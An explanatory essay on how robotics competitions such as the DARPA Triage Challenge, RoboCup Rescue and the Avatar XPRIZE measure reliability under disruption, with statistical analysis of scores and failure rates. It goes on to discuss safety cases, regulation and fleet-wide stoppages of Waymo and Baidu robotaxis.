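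The grand prize is strong evidence that RoboScout's robots could do the whole task under difficult conditions, since the team had to get through the gates and the semi-final first. It is weaker evidence about how often they fail, because each of the four semi-finalists had two runs by day and two by night, and only the better of each pair counted. The two finalists then had one more run each, so a team could lose most of its robots in two of its five teaming runs and still win.

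The autonomy bonus also mattered more on a course of this size. In the teaming score, locating one of the 54 casualties at the start of the run earns less than half a point, so the 15-point bonus is worth about as much as locating 32 of them at the start.

### What a lost radio link costs

The robots send triage reports by radio to the team's base station, which forwards them to DARPA by cable. DARPA scores the reports based on when they arrive, so a team loses points if the radio link breaks, even if the robot has already found the casualty. The number of points lost depends on what the robot does while the link is down.

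Suppose the team in the earlier example, which finds 20 casualties at a steady pace over 15 minutes, loses the radio link to all its robots for 3 minutes.

| What happens | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| No break in contact | 50 |
| Break from minute 3 to 6; robots keep searching and send their reports afterwards | 48 |
| Break from minute 3 to 6; robots wait for contact | 36 |
| Break from minute 12 to 15; robots wait | 48 |

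Robots that keep working lose 2 points, rather than the 14 they would lose by waiting. The table also shows how much luck matters when nobody controls when a fault occurs, because a robot loses seven times as many points from the same break early in the run as at the end.

DARPA's earlier Subterranean Challenge, held from 2018 to 2021, required this ability. Robots explored tunnels, caves and the underground parts of buildings, looking for objects such as backpacks and phones. Rock and concrete block radio signals within a few bends, so a human supervisor at the entrance could not steer a robot through the whole course. The robots had to choose their own routes, build their own maps and record what they found. Some dropped small radio relays to extend the network. Others had to return to radio range to report.

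A robot that has found three objects while out of communication range must decide whether to explore further or go back and report them. If it goes on and breaks down, the team loses all three findings. Turning back early protects the results but leaves less time for searching. Sending a second robot to collect the data, or leaving a relay at the last junction, reduces the risk without bringing the first robot back.

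The DARPA Subterranean Challenge used different underground settings partly so that teams could not rely on a single one. Team Explorer, with members from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, outscored 10 competitors in the first scored event (Spice, 2019, *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). Team CoSTAR won the next event, which was held in an urban setting (The Robot Report, 2020, *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge*).

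Underground walls disrupt communication realistically, but they make robots hard to compare because robots that take different routes lose contact in different places. One robot may have handled the loss better than another or simply met less of it. RoboCup Rescue, an international contest for rescue robots, addresses this with a system called vSTING, which lets organisers deliberately degrade the connection between a robot and its operator in a controlled way.

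Different network problems affect the operator in different ways. Reduced capacity makes the video blurred or jerky. Lost messages cause gaps in the picture or missing commands. Delay makes steering dangerous even when the picture is perfect. With a round-trip delay of one second, a robot driving at half a metre per second moves half a metre between recording a hole in the floor and receiving the command to stop. It moves further while the operator reacts.

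Because organisers can repeat the same degradation, they can compare the same robot's performance across runs. A run with a good connection serves as the golden run, and runs with increasing delay show how much delay it takes for performance to start falling. A robot that can stop at the hole without help should lose much less performance than one that depends on its operator. On a real site, however, the connection also depends on where the robot goes, and a capable robot can improve it by turning round.

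### Flying without dependable satellite navigation

The Triage Challenge relies heavily on GPS. DARPA gives teams the coordinates of the boundary that their robots must not cross, requires every active robot to report its GPS position at least once a second, and asks for casualties' positions as latitude and longitude. Teams that mark the boundary another way must agree on a solution with DARPA. A robot that loses the satellite signal must therefore find its way without GPS and still prove that it is inside the permitted area.

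The Fully Autonomous Flight challenge from SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, centres on flying drones without dependable satellite navigation. Drones commonly estimate how far they have travelled by tracking features on the ground with a camera and combining their apparent movement with measurements of acceleration and rotation. But small errors add up, even when nothing has failed. If the estimate is wrong by 1 percent of the distance flown, it will be 20 metres off after 2 kilometres. To remove the error, the drone needs to recognise a known landmark or match its surroundings to a map.

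Camera navigation can also fail over a lake or a uniform field, where there are few features to follow, or when glare from a low sun obscures the image. In the SAPIENCE drone contests, a team from Klagenfurt in Austria prepared for such failures with drones that switch automatically from camera to GPS navigation.

Switching from camera-based positioning to GPS can itself cause problems. Suppose the camera estimate has drifted by 5 metres when the drone switches to GPS. The estimated position jumps by 5 metres although the drone has not moved, and a simple controller will fly the drone 5 metres to compensate. Near a wall, this could cause a crash. A safer design calculates the difference between the two estimates before switching and moves the target position by the same amount, or changes gradually from one estimate to the other.

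The drone must also detect when the camera estimate has gone wrong. It can count how many visual features it is still following, or compare the camera's estimate of movement with that of the motion sensors. If it switches to GPS too readily, it may jump back and forth between two positions, but if it waits too long, the bad estimate will already have moved it off course. Switching to GPS helps when the sun blinds the camera, but would make matters worse if someone were also spoofing the satellite signal.

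To score how well a system handles camera failure, organizers have to cause the failure themselves, for example by covering the lens at a set moment, rather than rely on sunlight to cause it.

### Ten minutes to stop a wildfire

In 2023, XPRIZE launched an $11 million wildfire competition with separate tracks for detecting fires from space and for responding to them autonomously. It named the awardees on 23 September 2026 (XPRIZE, 2026). The original goal for the autonomous track was to find and put out a dangerous fire anywhere within 1,000 square kilometres in 10 minutes or less, while leaving harmless decoy fires alone.

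That goal leaves almost no time for recovery. A drone stationed at the centre of a circle of 1,000 square kilometres would be nearly 18 kilometres from the edge. To get there in 10 minutes, it would have to average 107 kilometres per hour, even if it took off the moment the fire started. If detection takes 3 minutes, the required speed rises to 153 kilometres per hour, and the drone would arrive just as time ran out. A second attempt after a missed water drop would need another aircraft already on its way. Several smaller bases would shorten the flights but add more equipment that has to work on the day.

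The chain is also less reliable than any of its parts. If an entrant's detection, launch, navigation and suppression each succeed 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, the entrant completes the whole task in only about 66 percent of attempts ($0.9^4$). The Triage Challenge avoids part of this problem by scoring the components in separate gates before it combines them.

### Planned and accidental disruption

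Field contests mix disruptions that the organisers chose with others that the site, the weather or the machines produce. DARPA treats them differently:

| Disruption | Origin | Consequence in the Triage Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness, smoke, rubble, changing casualties | Planned by DARPA | Part of the test |
| No internet or cloud computing | DARPA's rule, since disasters often cut these services | Software must run on site |
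| Lost radio contact indoors | The building; DARPA expects it but does not schedule it | Small drones should land and stay down |
| Breakdown or empty battery | The team's equipment | No outside help unless the robot gets back |
| Lightning, rain or high wind | The weather | Officials may delay or cancel the run and allow another attempt |

Heat, glare and faulty wiring are harder to classify. DARPA excludes extreme temperatures but not ordinary hot weather, in which a computer in a closed case may overheat. It plans for flashing lights, but the angle of the sun depends on when a team runs. A connector that shakes loose on rough ground is in one sense the team's fault, but the organisers chose the terrain that exposed the fault. A team can ask for another attempt only if an emergency or something outside its control stopped the run, and the chief judge decides whether to allow it.

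These accidental disruptions are valuable because neither the organisers nor the teams selected them. They are also the easiest to lose from the record, since a results table would show a robot with a loose connector only as a low score. Organisers could preserve this information by publishing which robots stopped in each run, when, and why. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the loose connector as an intermittent fault on a test bench would then know when the fault occurred and what the robot did next.

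## How much a competition score says about reliability

Battelle's team, DART, won the 2025 Triage Challenge event but came fourth on one of the two courses. The event ran from 26 September to 3 October in Perry, Georgia, according to DARPA. Each team had one scored run on each course, the aircraft crash and the night ambush. The results in DARPA's *Systems Competition* include these seven teams:

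| Team | Aircraft crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

The two run columns in DARPA's list have no headings. But the key lists the crash first, and DARPA's separate account of the event gives 247 and 192 as night scores.

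The teams ranked very differently on the two courses. The rank correlation was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only seven teams, that figure is too uncertain to rule out a strong relation or none.

DART had the highest total mainly because scores varied more at the crash site (33 to 536) than at night (110 to 279). If DARPA had added places instead of points, DART (first at the crash site and fourth at night), RoboScout (second and third) and Coordinated Robotics (fourth and first) would have tied.

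A simple model shows why two runs can't settle which team was best. The score of team $t$ on course $c$ is

$$s_{tc} = m + a_t + b_c + g_{tc} + e_{tc}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_t$ is the team's general skill and $b_c$ is how easy the course is. The term $g_{tc}$ is how well the team's robots suit that course, and $e_{tc}$ is luck, such as a cable that shakes loose. Each team ran each course once, so $g_{tc}$ and $e_{tc}$ can't be separated. UAS-DTU, for example, may have scored 169 points more at night because its sensors suited the dark, or because something broke during the day. A second run on each course would have given a rough idea of which it was.

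Scores from different years are even harder to compare. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams, describes larger scenes, more casualties and work at night in the second year. DART's rise from 92.5 points in 2024 to 728 in 2025 therefore doesn't measure its progress. RoboScout won the 2026 final, as Violante reports, but on a different course, under different rules and after another year of development.

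### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a robot has the same chance $p$ of failing in every run. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean record unlikely, and at 95 percent confidence the highest value still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
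|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Two clean runs are weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because one that fails three runs out of four still has a 6 percent chance of completing both.

Comparing two robots takes even more runs. If one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, each needs about 200 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

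The formula assumes that runs are independent and alike. Suppose that on one day in ten, a badly fitted connector makes a robot fail every run. If the robot is tested 30 times on a single day, it has a 90 percent chance of a perfect record. If it instead had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in each run, that chance would be only 4 percent. The 9.5 percent limit would be badly misleading for the robot with the connector problem, because its 30 runs amount to one test of the connector.

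Repeated tests of the same layout cause a similar problem. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone contest at a 2022 robotics conference in which one team tested its controller three times on each of ten simulated obstacle layouts and reported 90 percent success. If all 30 flights were independent, three failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 24 percent. But if one layout caused all three failures, the result is closer to one failure in ten independent flights, and the limit rises to 39 percent.

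A points total also doesn't show how many failures occurred. DART's 192 points at night could come from robots that worked throughout but diagnosed badly, or from accurate robots that broke down halfway. To use the formula, organisers have to define failure before the event, for example as missing a bleeding casualty for more than five minutes.

### Twenty-eight runs with remote-controlled robots

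The ANA Avatar XPRIZE is unusual because organisers, judges and entrants together published an analysis of its scoring. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) examines the final, held in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. Judges controlled the robots remotely after at most an hour of training, so the results provide no evidence about autonomy, but the statistical problems are the same as for autonomous robots.

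Hauser and colleagues looked at whether the score measures the right thing (validity) and whether a repeat gives a similar result (reliability). Reliability in this sense is a property of the score rather than the robot.

The course had ten tasks in a fixed order, including flipping a switch, picking out a heavy canister, using a drill and finding a rough rock by touch. Each task was worth one point, and judges awarded up to five more points for how well they could see, hear and feel present through the robot. A run ended when the team failed a task or reached the 25-minute time limit. Sixteen teams ran on the first day and the best 12 ran again on the second, for a total of 28 runs.

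Most of the judges' points changed by no more than half a point between runs. Task points varied more. A few teams gained two points, usually after better training for the judge or changes to the robot. One team lost five after a software or network failure early in its second run. Only the better run counted, so this failure had no effect on the ranking. Four teams completed all ten tasks, two of them in both runs and two in only one, but all four have ten task points in the final table.

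These differences between runs reflect the operators and the wireless network as well as the robots. Different judges operated a team's robot on the two days, and the judges had more practice by the second day. The wireless network was unreliable in parts of the arena, which delayed teams whose systems needed a manual restart after losing the connection.

Some of the best robots showed resilience. NimbRo and Pollen Robotics, which finished first and second, each had a run in which one arm stopped working and the operator carried on with the other. The score counted the completed tasks but not the recovery from the arm failures.

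Validity was the bigger problem. Pollen Robotics rose from 12th in the semi-final to second in the final, while iCub fell from second to 14th. Between the two rounds, the share of points based on the judges' impressions dropped from about two thirds to one third. The final also required robots to run on batteries and wireless links, drive further and handle objects more precisely. Both rankings could be accurate, because the two rounds measured different abilities.

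### A contest that almost everybody failed

At the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC) 2020 in Abu Dhabi, the scores were too low to support much of a ranking. Robots had to chase a drone and pop balloons, build walls, and put out fires, and a Grand Challenge then combined these tasks. *Target Chase, Wall Building, and Fire Fighting* (Beul, Schwarz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the teams did so badly that the organisers withheld the Grand Challenge prize money on the jury's advice.

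Beul and colleagues were part of the University of Bonn's Team NimbRo, which came second. They blame late rule changes and the effort of preparing for seven different tasks. Their explanation is plausible, because when nearly all teams underperform, there is probably a shared cause, though entrants do have an interest in blaming the rules.

Only one of 17 teams scored any points for wall building in the Grand Challenge. The top three teams overall scored zero, yet they ranked 7th, 8th and 9th in it because the organisers broke ties by how much time each team had left. The organisers then added up each team's ranks, and a team from Prague, Pennsylvania and New York beat NimbRo with a total of 11 against 12. These two teams had also tied on points in firefighting. If tied teams had shared a rank, the winning margin would have been three instead of one.

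A high rank doesn't guarantee good performance either. In the separate wall-building contest, NimbRo came second with a drone and a ground robot. In its best run, the drone tried to place ten bricks and succeeded with two. It set most of the others down slightly off-centre, and the wind from its rotors blew them off the wall.

### Which failures reach the score

At the first Triage Challenge event, in 2024, each team had three runs, and its final score was the average of the best two. DARPA's *Systems Competition* results for that year show that 13 of the 33 runs scored zero, but only one of the 11 teams had a final score of zero.

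The choice of rule can even reverse the order of two teams:

| Rule | Engineering Dynamics (0, 62, 0) | UAS-DTU (13, 54, 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 62 | 54 |
| Average of best two | 31 | 40.5 |
| Average of all three | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Worst run | 0 | 13 |

Counting only the best run is reasonable when the organisers want to know what a technology can do, but it makes robots look more dependable than they are. A robot that finishes half its runs has a 75 percent chance of finishing at least one of two. The Avatar final used this rule, and the 2026 Triage semi-final applied it to each pair of runs.

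Penalties can change how teams compete. In the Avatar final, pressing the emergency stop ended the run. Judges noticed that a few teams hesitated to press it, and some of their robots were then too damaged for a second attempt. In the 2025 Triage event, a correct report on severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. A coin toss would gain 1 point per casualty on average, so teams had little reason to have their software report that it couldn't tell.

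Resets make it harder to tell how much of a score the robot earned without its crew's help. *Autonomous Fire Fighting with a UAV-UGV Team at MBZIRC 2020* (Quenzel, Splietker and colleagues, 2021) describes how NimbRo's ground robot stopped in front of its first fire because of a software fault. The team reset the robot and fixed the fault, and the robot then earned the full score for that fire. If it had been working alone in a collapsed building, it would have stayed where it stopped. The team also needed a safety pilot for each drone and at least one more person to watch the software and reconfigure it during resets.

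RoboCup Rescue comes closer to measuring reliability because its robots repeat the same task. The rules in *2025 Championship, Salvador, Brazil* (RoboCupRescue Robot League, 2025) give each team 20-minute trials in standard test lanes, with terrain such as gravel, stairs or ramps. In a single-lane trial, a robot first has 10 minutes to cross the lane up to ten times. If it gets stuck, the team may carry it back to the previous end zone for a 2-minute penalty.

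The league describes the number of repetitions as statistically significant, but after ten clean crossings a robot's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Three such trials, or 30 clean crossings, would lower that limit to 9.5 percent if the crossings were independent. Many of the robots are remotely controlled, so their results describe the robot and its operator together.

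The league's repetitions are more informative about reliability than its points. Suppose one robot crosses the lane in a minute but gets stuck once, losing half a minute plus the 2-minute penalty, and completes seven crossings. A slower robot that takes 90 seconds per crossing and never gets stuck completes six, so it scores lower than the robot that people had to rescue.

The bonus for autonomy has a larger effect. An autonomous crossing earns 10 points, while a crossing earns 1 if an operator controls the robot remotely or takes over partway. A robot that crosses alone three times and needs help seven times gets 37 points, while one that an operator steers perfectly ten times gets 10. This encourages teams to attempt autonomy, which is the league's aim, but a fire brigade can't tell from the total which robot is more likely to reach the other end. Teams may also drop several of their preliminary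 scores. The score sheet records each crossing, so the league could publish success rates without changing the contest.

### Tuned to the course or caught out by it

Critics argue that contests reward machines built for one course. The Avatar teams learned the tasks five months before the final and received sample objects very similar to the real ones. Several built special hardware or software for the drill and the rock. Hauser and colleagues observe that the best robots met the needs of the contest without exceeding them.

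The competition rules specified two possible fire positions in the kitchen, so team NimbRo programmed its firefighting ground robot to drive to those two spots instead of searching the building. Quenzel and colleagues recommend such simplifications because they make a system easier to test. This approach was a sensible way to win points, but the robot's full score is no evidence that it could find a fire anywhere else.

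Defenders of competitions reply that a contest takes robots out of the laboratory, on a date the team can't move. NimbRo's firefighting drone, which crashed into a building during the Grand Challenge, shows how much this can reveal. The drone started in a narrow gap between the building and the operators' booth, where satellite positioning was poor. It calculated a correction while its satellite position was drifting, and so began the challenge with an error of about 20 metres. Its laser-based positioning could have corrected this, but it was switched off throughout the event. The team's monitoring software didn't check that component, because nobody had expected it to be off.

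In tests at home after repairs, the same drone found and sprayed a mock fire in all seven attempts. Seven successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 35 percent. More importantly, the home tests didn't include the narrow start position or the rush that led to the mistake.

The Avatar contest had similar cases. Three finalists, including iCub, had done their semi-final tests in their own laboratories, so they had never used the competition's network. They were among the teams with the worst network problems in the final. Another team's robot lost the use of an arm when a judge flexed its arms during a conversation and accidentally unplugged a connector.

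The 2022 drone contest offers a way to measure tuning. Teetaert and colleagues describe four simulated levels, followed by flights with a real drone. The gates and obstacles stayed in known positions on the two easier levels and moved on the two harder ones. The team from the University of Science and Technology of China ranked highest for safety and speed on both easier levels, but last of the three finalists on both harder ones. Another finalist, Ekumen, led on the harder levels but came last with the real drone because its software needed more computing time than a real flight allowed. The overall winner, H², was best with the real drone, but it got two thirds of its points for efficient use of data and computing and would have come third on safety and speed alone.

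One side of the dispute is right about successes and the other about failures. A success on a known course may depend on details that won't recur, so it is weak evidence about other sites. A failure on such a course is more informative, because the robot failed even though its builders knew what was coming. Still, the design may not be at fault. Quenzel and colleagues attribute their failures to insufficient testing and last-minute changes. A company with months to prepare might avoid these problems, but a rescue team might not, since it also has to set up quickly in unfamiliar places.

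Good teams try to reduce surprises by rehearsing. RoboScout stages its own mass-casualty scenario before each event, and its leader, Paley, told the University of Maryland (2025) that "there are a million ways for a complex system like this to break". Rehearsal improves the robots, but it also makes the contest a weaker test of how they cope with the unexpected.

### Making scores more informative

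The easiest improvement is for organisers to publish every run, including resets and runs that don't count, and to report the number of failures using a definition fixed in advance. They could still award prizes for the best run but list the average and worst results beside it, since the worst run may matter most to a buyer.

More repetition would help, but full missions take a long time. The nine teams at the 2025 Triage event had runs of just under 30 minutes, so thirty runs per team would take about 135 hours on one course, not counting setup. Short tasks are much easier to repeat, and RoboCup Rescue runs ten lanes at once. A contest could therefore measure basic skills in dozens of short trials and use a few full missions to check whether the skills work together. The short trials should be spread over several days so that a badly fitted connector on one day doesn't decide the whole result.

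The machine also has to stay the same during these trials. If a team rewrites its software after each failure, the runs no longer test the same system, so the formula for the failure rate doesn't apply. Organisers could freeze hardware and software for one block of runs and allow repairs afterwards. Entrants would have less chance to learn on site, which is one of the main reasons they come.

Hauser and colleagues suggest limiting tuning by withholding task details until a few days before the event, or by announcing far more tasks than the contest will use. They would also let robots collect points across separate tasks, as in a decathlon, so that a robot that can't use the drill can still attempt the rock task. This would show more of what each robot can do, although a real mission often ends at the first task a robot can't complete.

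Beul and colleagues ask for a trial event before the competition to find problems with the rules and equipment. A trial might have prevented some of the failures at MBZIRC 2020, but rehearsing on the same course would remove much of the surprise. Organisers could avoid this by holding the trial at a different site under the same rules. They could then score each robot's first run on the unfamiliar competition course separately from its later runs. The difference between the scores would show how much the robot depends on knowing the course.

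## From test results to safer operation

Few contest robots go into service, so contests have to influence working robots in other ways. One way is to turn contest tasks into standard test methods, which buyers can repeat without waiting for the next event.

### Contest tasks as standard tests

According to NIST's *ARIAC 2025*, the agency uses what it learns from ARIAC, its simulated factory contest, "to shape standard metrics and test methods". Downs, Kootbally and colleagues (2021) argue in *Assessing Industrial Robot agility through international competitions* that smaller manufacturers need robots that can adapt to change.

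That is a statement of purpose and doesn't show that any standard changed. ARIAC's total score would make a poor standard metric because it depends on how well the other teams did. A single challenge with a fixed measure, such as the share of dropped parts that a robot replaces within 30 seconds, would be better suited to a standard.

The link between test results and safer operation is clearer for response robots, which fire brigades and bomb squads send into dangerous places. NIST developed test lanes with ramps, steps and uneven blocks, and the standards organisation ASTM International published them as standard test methods. RoboCup Rescue uses lanes of the same kind. A fire brigade can therefore ask a supplier for results on a lane that many other robots have crossed. These lanes test robustness to rough terrain, though, so a robot can do well on them without coping with a failed sensor.

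NIST's *Spotlight* (June 2026) describes ManipulationNet, a robot test that accepts entries at any time. Entrants film their robot putting a peg into smaller and smaller holes. An AI system scores the video, experts check the score, and a leaderboard compares robots from around the world. Continuous entry makes it easier to collect many results, but it loses the advantages of a fixed date.

### What the teams took with them

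Contests also train people, and self-driving cars are the best-known example. In March 2004 no vehicle finished DARPA's Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the $1 million prize went unclaimed. DARPA ran the race again 19 months later and Stanford won. Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 Urban Challenge, in which the cars had to merge, park and cross intersections among other traffic. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo. Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, later ran the project.

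The move of these engineers from contest teams to companies is well documented, though some of them might have built self-driving cars without the contests. They brought knowledge of how to make one car drive itself, but they could not have learned from races between single cars how hundreds would behave together in a city.

Other contests led to much less. DARPA's UAVForge contest of 2011 and 2012 sought a backpack-sized surveillance drone, but none of the 140 teams met its requirements. DARPA also planned three contests to design an infantry fighting vehicle. It paid $1 million to the winners of the first in 2013, then dropped the other two and passed the technology to a manufacturing institute. The failed race of 2004 would have looked much like UAVForge if DARPA had not held more races after it.

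### One test result in a safety case

Before a company puts a driverless car on the road, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for autonomous vehicles should cover but doesn't set a pass mark. California now makes a safety case compulsory, and the state DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence on five subjects: functional safety (what happens when parts fail), safety of the intended function (what happens when every part works but the design can't handle the situation), artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations.

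Suppose a manufacturer blacks out the front camera in 299 simulated drives, and the car pulls onto the shoulder every time. If the drives are independent and realistic, the failure rate after a blackout is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This result supports only part of the argument:

| Claim | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a failed camera | 299 blackouts, all detected | Frozen or slightly wrong images |
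| It then stops in a safe place | 299 stops on the shoulder | Roads without a shoulder, dense traffic |
| The simulator is realistic enough | A few repeats on a test track | Weather, ageing parts, slow hardware |
| Somebody helps the passengers | Records of past calls | Many cars calling at once |

The result also applies to only one version of the software, and an update like the one behind the MK30 crashes could invalidate it.

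To calculate the risk from the 1 percent figure, the manufacturer needs to know how often cameras fail. If they fail once in 100,000 hours of driving, there would be at most one unsafe stop in 10 million hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take almost three years to drive that long. But this calculation assumes that cameras fail independently, so a safety case could be correct about each car and still omit failures that affect the whole fleet. If a faulty update blacked out the cameras of all 1,000 cars on the same morning, the city could have 10 unsafe stops and 990 cars on the shoulder.

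### What the rules require when a car can't continue

A United Nations forum approved its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test tools, and continuously monitor cars in service. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

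Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, emphasises that the draft relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. Japan's representative likewise said in March 2026, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. A fault-injection result is therefore mostly one piece of evidence among many. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how a driving feature responds to failures, including by using fallback or redundancy or by removing some driving functions.

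The UN text calls the state that a car reaches after its fallback a mitigated risk condition, and manufacturers have to report cases in which a car needed to reach it and failed. *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering organisation SAE, pointed out that this item in the draft did not require a report when a car reached that state in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place. Stopping in the middle of an intersection could therefore count as a successful fallback. GlobalAutoRegs records that negotiators changed the fallback requirements again before adoption.

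California's definition has a similar weakness. The end state, called a minimal risk condition, is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. But the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a manufacturer to describe how a car with a dangerous system failure can come to a controlled stop, if practicable at a safe distance from active traffic lanes. A driverless car must have a monitored communication link that uses a redundant network, and the manufacturer must explain what happens when the link fails.

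California also requires 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Fifty cars averaging 20 miles per hour could complete each phase in 50 hours. That much driving is enough to find common problems, but a test fleet could easily finish without encountering a citywide emergency.

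### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars did meet one. On a Saturday just before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. The company's account, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), together with the press reports, gives this sequence:

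1. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, so the cars had a rule for this situation.
2. At some intersections, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it could cross.
3. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.
4. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams.
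5. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This may be the number of stops rather than the number of cars, because Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city.

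Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That count is good evidence that the four-way-stop rule usually worked, but it doesn't include failed crossings or waiting times. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised but wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

Waymo's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the remote workers' suggestions, or that Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which would require staff to free certain cars before others.

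Smith has argued for four years that a stop should meet a minimum standard before it counts as a minimal risk condition. A car that stops in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably still relying on a person to rescue it, so Smith questions whether it qualifies as SAE Level 4, the category for cars that handle their own fallback.

### How a small delay stops a large fleet

A simple model shows why the problem depends on fleet size. Let $m$ be the number of remote workers, $s$ the time to answer one request, and $\tau$ the average time a car drives between requests. The workers can answer at most $m/s$ requests a minute, so the average number of cars they can keep moving is at most

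$$M_{\max} = \frac{m\,\tau}{s}$$

Waymo hasn't published its staffing, so these numbers are invented. Ten workers each take one minute per request, and 200 cars are in the affected area. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, so $M_{\max}$ is 600 and the cars rarely wait. In a power cut, each car asks after every five minutes of driving, so $M_{\max}$ falls to 50 and about 150 cars are standing still at any time. On average, each car drives for 5 minutes and then waits for 15.

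With 60 cars, the same team could answer nearly every request without a long queue. Beyond 60, each additional car would leave roughly one more stationary. This fits Waymo's statement that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Doubling the staff in the example would still leave 100 cars stationary. If each car requested confirmation only once every 25 minutes, nearly all of them could keep moving.

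Waymo's main fix was of the second kind. It gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency.

Failures with a shared cause make a fleet dangerous even when nobody has to answer requests. Suppose each car spends one hour in every 1,000 stopped in a traffic lane. If the stops are independent, a fleet of 1,000 has about one stopped car at any time, and other drivers go around it. If the stops share a cause and happen together, no cars stop for about six weeks, and then all 1,000 stop at once for an hour. Each car's record is the same in both cases, but in the second, the stopped cars block the detours, the tow trucks and one another.

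### What California's rules would have changed

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, but they were not originally a response to the power cut. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) dates from eight months before it. Several of the requirements still match what went wrong:

| Problem in December 2025 | New requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city in one case | Staff must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds | A quick answer may not free the car |
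| Cars obstructed firefighters | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | A car stuck in traffic can't leave |
| The length of the obstructions stayed secret | Companies must report immobilised vehicles | Reports come after the event |
| Too many cars needed help | The state can limit fleet size when safety requires it | Officials need to know what size is safe |

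The emergency line and the two-minute rule apply from July 2026. They should reduce the harm once cars have stopped, but neither prevents the first stop. San Francisco officials also want to use a federal grant to develop joint emergency plans with the companies. They had reason to expect trouble. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies.

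### The stoppages of 2026

The largest fleet stoppage of 2026 involved Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China. Cars began stopping on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026). Police found no injuries and blamed a "system failure".

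*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Other drivers rear-ended some of them. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the in-car phone brought effective help.

A failure in the shared cloud service may stop every car that depends on it at once, whereas a failed antenna stops only one car. The cloud explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had not published the exact cause or its fixes. By then Baidu had restarted a limited service in Wuhan's outer districts.

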